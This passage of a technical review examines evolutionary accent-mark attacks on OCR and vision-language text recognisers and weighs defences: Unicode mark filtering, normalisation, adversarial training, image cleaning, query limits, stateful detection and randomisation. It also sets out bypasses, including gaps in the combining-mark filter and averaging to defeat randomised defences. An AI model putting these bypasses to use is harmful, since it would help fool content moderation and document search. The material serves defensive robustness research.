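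This fits the explanation, but scripts differ in other ways too. A typical rare script had only one usable font, for example, while the Latin alphabet had 1,907. The team also ranked scripts by how common they are on the web, which is only a stand-in for how common they are in the models' training data.

In a second experiment, Kargaran and colleagues told GPT-4.1 the language, the script and exactly which characters each picture contained, in sorted order. Accuracy on Chinese characters rose by more than 20 percentage points. Without the hint, the model had tended to replace rare characters with common ones that looked similar. The hint made no difference for 125 of the 149 scripts in this test, which suggests that the model couldn't recognise their characters even with a list of them.

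An accented English sentence doesn't quite match either case, because the letters are familiar and only the marks are rare. A model that replaces unfamiliar shapes with familiar ones might correctly read "c̖" as "c", which would defeat the attack. But it might also read a letter with a stroke through it as a different letter. So an accent's rarity alone doesn't predict whether it will cause a misreading.

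The benchmark can't settle this, partly because of its scoring. It compares four versions of each transcription, one of them with the combining marks removed, with the correct text and keeps the best score, so an error that involves only a mark may not count. This is reasonable for comparing scripts but hides much of what an accent test would need to measure.

### The experiment that would settle it

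The direct test would repeat the attack from *When Vision Fails* on current models, with the same sentences, font, list of 73 marks and budget of up to five. An equal number of random placements would serve as the control, as in the test proposed for TrOCR. If the genetic algorithm clearly beat random placement, current models would have weak points that benchmarks with fixed alterations could miss. The test should also include TrOCR, so that any difference between old and new models couldn't come from a change in the set-up. At 352 queries per sentence for each of the two methods, 500 sentences would take 352,000 queries per model at one budget. A first trial with 50 sentences would take 35,200.

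Vision-language models are harder to test than TrOCR because the correct output depends on the instruction. A good model should include the accents if asked to copy the text exactly, but leave them out if asked for the intended sentence. The program should therefore give every model the same instruction and remove accents from the output before comparing it with the clean sentence.

The models can also give different answers to the same input. Suppose a model misreads 3% of pictures by chance. A search with 352 queries would then produce about ten such misreadings and keep the worst, even if the accents hadn't caused it. Random placement would benefit from these chance errors too. To correct for this, the researchers should resubmit each final sentence, perhaps ten times, along with the clean version, and count only misreadings that recur with the accents.

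People would also have to confirm that the final sentences are readable. Recording which marks the successful attacks used would test the rarity explanation. If models misread text because the marks are unfamiliar, the search should favour marks that few languages use over the acute accent, which appears in many.

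## What protects a text recogniser against these searches?

Deleting combining marks before the software draws the text stops the accent attack in *When Vision Fails*. But the filter that Boucher and colleagues propose misses many other marks, and deleting marks destroys meaning in languages such as Yorùbá. Deleting marks also does nothing when the attacker supplies a picture. Training on altered text has produced large gains for pictures, although the tests used fixed images, not a search. Defences against the search itself, such as query limits, seem to have no published tests on text recognisers.

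### Deleting the marks before drawing the text

Boucher and colleagues recommend removing every character from U+0300 to U+036F before rendering, which takes one search-and-replace. All 73 marks in their attack lie in that range, so none would appear in the rendered image.

This restores the guarantee that the OCR defence lost when attackers switched to visible marks. Let r(t) be the string t after deletion. If an attacker makes t′ by adding marks from this range to t, then r(t′) = r(t), so the recogniser receives the same picture for both strings, however long the attacker searches. The paper reports no experiment with the filter, but the result for these marks follows from the deletion rule alone.

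The paper's claim that the filter "fully mitigates this attack vector" is too strong, however. Its count of 256 combining marks covers five blocks, or groups of neighbouring code points, and the filter removes only the first:

| Block of combining marks | Range | Removed? |
|---|---|---|
| Main block | U+0300 to U+036F | Yes |
| Extended | U+1AB0 to U+1AFF | No |
| Supplement | U+1DC0 to U+1DFF | No |
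| For symbols | U+20D0 to U+20FF | No |
| Half marks | U+FE20 to U+FE2F | No |

The second and third ranges come from the Unicode Consortium's *Combining Diacritical Marks Extended* and *Combining Diacritical Marks Supplement* charts, and the fourth comes from a font listing by openSUSE, a Linux project. The main block has 112 marks, so the filter misses the other 144.

How much this matters depends on the font. According to the paper, Arial Unicode MS lacks these 144 marks, so they would probably appear as placeholders. In a font with wider coverage, or in software that takes missing characters from other fonts, they would appear as ordinary accents.

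Adding the other four blocks to the filter is easy, but some marks would still get through. Many scripts have their own marks, such as the Arabic vowel signs, and software may draw those on Latin letters too.

### Letters with the accent built in

The filter also misses accented letters that Unicode stores as one character. An attacker can replace "c" with "ć" (U+0107), which contains no separate mark to delete.

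The remedy is to split such letters into base letters and accents before filtering. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines a form called NFD, which separates a letter from its accents, and a form called NFC, which joins them again where a ready-made letter exists. Web standards recommend NFC, so a program may well convert its input to NFC before the filter runs. That merges a "c" and a separate accent into "ć", and the filter then misses an accent it would otherwise have caught.

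Suppose an attacker alters "Oxford" by replacing the "O" with the single precomposed character "Ó", adding a grave accent (U+0316) below the "x", replacing the second "o" with the Danish letter "ø", and adding an arrow from the symbols block (U+20D7) above the "r".

| Step | Code points | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Altered word | 00D3 0078 0316 0066 00F8 0072 20D7 0064 | Óx̖før⃗d |
| Split the letters (NFD) | 004F 0301 0078 0316 0066 00F8 0072 20D7 0064 | Óx̖før⃗d |
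| Delete U+0300 to U+036F | 004F 0078 0066 00F8 0072 20D7 0064 | Oxfør⃗d |
| Delete the other four blocks | 004F 0078 0066 00F8 0072 0064 | Oxførd |

Without the splitting step, the "Ó" would have survived as well. The "ø" survives everything because Unicode defines it as a separate letter rather than an "o" with a stroke. The same is true of "đ", "ħ" and "ł". Removing these letters requires a map of look-alikes, which the OCR defence was supposed to make unnecessary.

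A developer should use NFD rather than NFKD, which also strips formatting and so would turn 2⁵ into 25. The Unicode Consortium warns against applying NFKD blindly to arbitrary text.

None of this helps when the attacker supplies a picture or a sheet of paper. Boucher and colleagues themselves describe how one side in a lawsuit could add accents to the documents it has to disclose and hand them over on paper. People could read the pages, but the other side's OCR software would misread them, so a keyword search might find nothing.

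### What deletion costs in Yorùbá

Turning "café" into "cafe" does an English reader little harm. In Yorùbá, which more than 50 million people speak, accents show the tone of a syllable, and tone distinguishes words. Oyerinde, Oyedele and Oyedele (2026), in *Yorùbá OCR*, list five words with the same letters:

| Word | Meaning |
|---|---|
| igba | two hundred |
| igbá | calabash |
| ìgbà | season or time |
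| ìgbá | garden egg |
| igbà | a type of rope |

After splitting and deletion, all five become "igba", and a translator has to guess the meaning from the rest of the sentence. Deletion also removes the dots that distinguish ẹ, ọ and ṣ from e, o and s.

The team's collection of 2,945 lines from Yorùbá schoolbooks contains 28,956 combining marks and 24,308 ready-made accented letters. These figures probably count many of the same accents twice, before and after splitting, because the first includes thousands of dots that are normally part of ready-made letters. If so, splitting the letters and deleting the marks would remove about ten marks from every line, while deleting without splitting would remove only about 4,600 across the whole collection, mostly tone marks on vowels that also have a dot, and leave the spelling inconsistent.

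Recognisers already lose most of these marks when they read Yorùbá from a picture. Oyerinde and colleagues measure this with a diacritic error rate. They divide the edit distance between the marks in the output and the correct marks by the number of correct marks, so a system that left out every mark would score 100%.

| System | Character error rate | Diacritic error rate |
|---|---|---|
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.5, trained further on Yorùbá | 96.5% | 77.6% |
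| Tesseract, Yorùbá setting | 124.4% | 87.1% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 253.5% | 152.2% |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.5, as released | 543.3% | 227.3% |

The last two systems did worse than they would have by leaving out every mark, because they added text that wasn't on the page. Even the best system got most characters wrong, so its 77.6% reflects poor transcription overall as well as misread accents.

When a user types Yorùbá into a rendered-text translator, the marks in the string are correct, and the filter discards information that the system already had. Deletion might do little harm on scanned pages while recognisers are this poor.

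A gentler filter would keep only the marks that the language uses, which for Yorùbá are the acute, the grave and the dot below. Allowing three marks instead of 73 cuts the number of ways to add five marks to a 40-character sentence from 2 × 10¹⁵ to about 250 million. The remaining combinations could still fool a recogniser, but many would also change the word for a human reader.

### Training on altered text, and its risk

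Where deleting the marks would do too much harm, Boucher and colleagues suggest adversarial training. The developer adds marks to sentences, renders them as images, and trains the model to return the correct text. Repeating the search on the trained model would be a fair test of this defence, but the paper reports no such test.

This kind of training can teach the model to ignore too much, because it rewards the model for giving the same answer however heavily the letters are marked. If some training examples are too heavily marked for people to read, the model learns to read text that people can't. An attacker could then write a message that looks like scribble to a moderator but that the model transcribes perfectly. A German translation model that has learned to ignore dots over vowels would also confuse "schön" (beautiful) with "schon" (already).

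The developer can limit the risk by checking that people can still read the training examples. A legibility model like the one Seth and colleagues built could do some of this checking, once trained on text with combining marks.

### ArmorOCR: learning from an easier view

*ArmorOCR* (August 2026) gives the most detailed evidence on training a current vision-language model to read altered text. The team trained Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, in two stages.

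The first stage uses two copies of the model, a student and a teacher. The student gets the altered picture, while the teacher gets a version that is easier to read, for example after shrinking or rotating it, along with the correct text and a description of the alteration. The student writes an answer, and training moves its probabilities for each word piece towards the teacher's. The student learns to read the altered picture in one pass, without transforming it first.

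The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model answers each question eight times, and training favours the better answers. It earns rewards for locating the text, transcribing it, doing both together and answering questions about it. The reward for a transcription is

1 − (edit distance / length of the longer text)

so the defender trains the model to reduce the same quantity that the accent search tries to increase.

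The team measured progress on its AdvSpot benchmark, 383 pictures of text that people can read but models often can't. Accuracy rose from 29.8% to 46.8% after the first stage and to 57.1% after the second. The best of the other models tested, Gemini-3.6-Flash, scored 47.6%. The gains varied widely with the type of alteration:

| Type of text | Before training | After both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Blended into an AI-generated picture | 5.7% | 82.9% |
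| Letters made of symbols | 0% | 68.6% |
| Letters made of lines | 2.9% | 54.3% |
| Letters made of dots | 23.3% | 63.3% |
| Patterns drawn over the text | 26.7% | 66.7% |
| Mirrored | 20.0% | 46.7% |
| Tiny | 60.0% | 57.1% |
| Low contrast | 45.7% | 42.9% |
| Stylised letters | 30.0% | 26.7% |

The other four types improved by 3 to 10 points. Each type has only 30 to 35 examples, so each of the three losses is one example.

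Two of these types resemble accents. Patterns drawn over text add strokes to intact letters, as accents do, and the training greatly improved the model's performance on them. But it made no real difference to performance on stylised letters, which have unusual shapes.

The improvement carries over to new variations of an alteration seen in training. After training on dots, stripes and curves drawn over text, the model read 58% of pictures with new patterns such as checkerboards and dashed lines, up from 4%. It is not known whether the improvement carries over to a different kind of alteration, such as accents chosen by a search.

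On three ordinary OCR benchmarks, the trained model did about as well as the original. On SmuggleBench, another test of hard-to-read text, the average score rose from 13.3% to 17.1%, but the handwriting score fell from 31.7% to 27.0%.

The team also tried to keep unreadable pictures out of the training data by using a larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, to reject synthetic pictures in which the alteration had destroyed the text. This is a sensible precaution against the risk that Boucher and colleagues describe, but a model isn't a reliable test of what people can read. Qwen3-VL-235B scored only 38.3% on AdvSpot, where people can read the text.

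### Cleaning the picture first

A developer can try to remove the alteration from the picture instead of retraining the recogniser. *TopoReformer* (Kumar, Aravinthakashan and colleagues, 2025) puts a second network in front of the recogniser to compress and rebuild each picture. This network is trained to preserve the overall structure of the shapes, such as which parts connect and where there are loops. The idea is that small pixel changes don't affect this structure, so they disappear when the network rebuilds the picture.

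The team tested it on an attack that uses the recogniser's gradients and disguises its changes as a watermark. An attack counted as successful if the recogniser returned the attacker's chosen text.

| Recogniser | Success without cleaning | Success with cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Rosetta | 99.8% | 44.1% |
| TRBA | 99.8% | 60.8% |
| STAR-Net | 98.9% | 65.2% |
| CRNN | 100% | 78.8% |
| RARE | 99.9% | 87.7% |

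Cleaning helped every recogniser, but the attack still succeeded on at least 44% of the pictures. The attacker also hadn't designed the watermarks to survive cleaning. When Kumar and colleagues gave the attacker a way around cleaning in tests on handwritten digits, one method succeeded 81% of the time.

The method looks poorly suited to accents, because the network learns to preserve separate shapes and loops. A dot above a letter is a separate shape, and a stroke through a "c" can close it into a loop. The network can't discard every small separate shape, because the dot on an "i" is one. An evolutionary attacker wouldn't need to know about the cleaning, since every query would go through it and the search would keep the changes that survived.

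### How the text is drawn

When a system draws text itself, its developer controls the font, the image size and where long lines are cut. Choosing these carefully may make accents easier to tell apart from letters.

If a line of 40 equally wide characters fills TrOCR's 384-pixel-wide input, each character is 9.6 pixels wide, less than the 16-pixel width of one model patch. If the program cuts the line in half and draws each half separately, each character is 19.2 pixels wide, which doubles the horizontal detail available to distinguish a small mark from the letter below it. Making the canvas wider doesn't help, because the model shrinks it to the same size.

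The way a program decides where to cut text can also give the attacker extra influence. If it cuts after every 20 code points, five added accents count as five code points and shift the later cuts, perhaps into the middle of a word that had been intact. Measuring the width of the drawn text avoids this, because a combining mark normally adds no width.

Boucher and colleagues call for rendering details to be published. Without them, two companies could use the same weights with different fonts and get different results, and a robustness test of one system would be weak evidence about the other. Keeping these details secret would offer little protection anyway, because a black-box attacker searches by querying the finished system and doesn't need to know the font.

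### Limiting the number of queries

The accent search makes at least 352 queries for each sentence. A limit of 100 similar queries would stop it after the 32 starting candidates and two generations.

Rate limits would make the search harder, but if one combination in 100 does enough damage, 100 random tries still have a 63% chance of finding one. An attacker can also open several accounts, or run the whole search on a downloaded recogniser and submit only the final result. Sun and colleagues list rate limits among the defences they didn't evaluate for DeepSeek-OCR, and there seem to be no published figures for other text recognisers.

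### Spotting a run of similar queries

An operator can also look for the search by storing past queries and comparing each new one with the most similar of them. This is called stateful detection. *AdvQDet* (2024) explains that it relies on attackers having to submit many similar inputs.

However, harmless inputs can also be similar. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) points out that comparing single queries causes false alarms, and that attackers can adjust the size of their changes to stay just below the detector's threshold.

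*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) adds a second test. Its detector first finds groups of similar images, using a comparison that includes a secret random element so that attackers can't easily design around it. It then checks whether the classifier's confidence scores depend on earlier ones, as they do in an attack, because the attacker uses each answer to choose the next query. Harmless video from a security camera also contains similar frames, but its scores should show no such pattern.

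The detection rate reached 100%, with false alarms on at most 6% of harmless sequences, compared with 97% and 42% for earlier detectors. Even 6% is a lot when attacks are rare. If one sequence in 1,000 is an attack, a 6% rate produces about 60 false alarms for each real attack.

These tests used image classifiers. Attacks could be harder to spot among documents, because thousands of customers may send in the same form with only a name and an amount changed. They should be easier to spot in typed text, because an operator can strip the marks from a copy of each string and compare the copies, which makes hundreds of accented versions of one sentence identical. The original string keeps its marks, so this defence could work for Yorùbá, whose spelling uses them. The attacker could respond by changing a few words in each query, but that would make the search noisier.

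### Changing the picture at random

A system could draw or resize the text slightly differently each time. The same candidate's fitness would then vary between queries, and the search would sometimes keep a candidate that had scored well only by chance.

An attacker can counter this randomness by averaging over repeated queries. Repeating each query nine times cuts the random variation to a third and raises the minimum number of queries from 352 to 3,168. Kumar and colleagues cite three randomness-based defences for image classifiers whose accuracy fell to nearly 0% under attacks that used averaging. Those attacks also used gradients, so an evolutionary search with access only to the output string might do worse. Sun and colleagues leave randomised preprocessing of OCR input to future work.

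Some ordinary processing already interferes with attacks on pixels. Sun and colleagues found that JPEG compression and rounding to 256 brightness levels can erase the small trial changes they use to estimate a gradient. These steps would not erase an accent mark, which is much larger.

### Comparing two readings

Different recognisers often make different mistakes, and most of the images that Xu and colleagues made to fool one recogniser did not fool another. A system could therefore run two recognisers and send the text to a person whenever they disagree. To get past this check, an attacker would have to make both return the same wrong text.

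The main drawback of comparing recognisers would be that they also disagree on unaltered text. If two recognisers each independently misread 1% of characters, at least one of them makes a mistake in 55% of 40-character sentences. The system would therefore have to tolerate small differences, but changing one letter is enough to turn "not" into "now". Sun and colleagues also propose checking outputs for consistency but don't test this, and nobody seems to have tested it against an evolutionary search on text recognisers.

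When the user submits a string, the program can check the OCR output without a second recogniser by stripping the marks from the string and comparing the two. If the string contains "tr̖ain" and the recogniser reads "tiain", the output won't match the stripped text, "train". A photograph or scanned page comes with no such string, so a second recogniser or a human reader has to provide the comparison.
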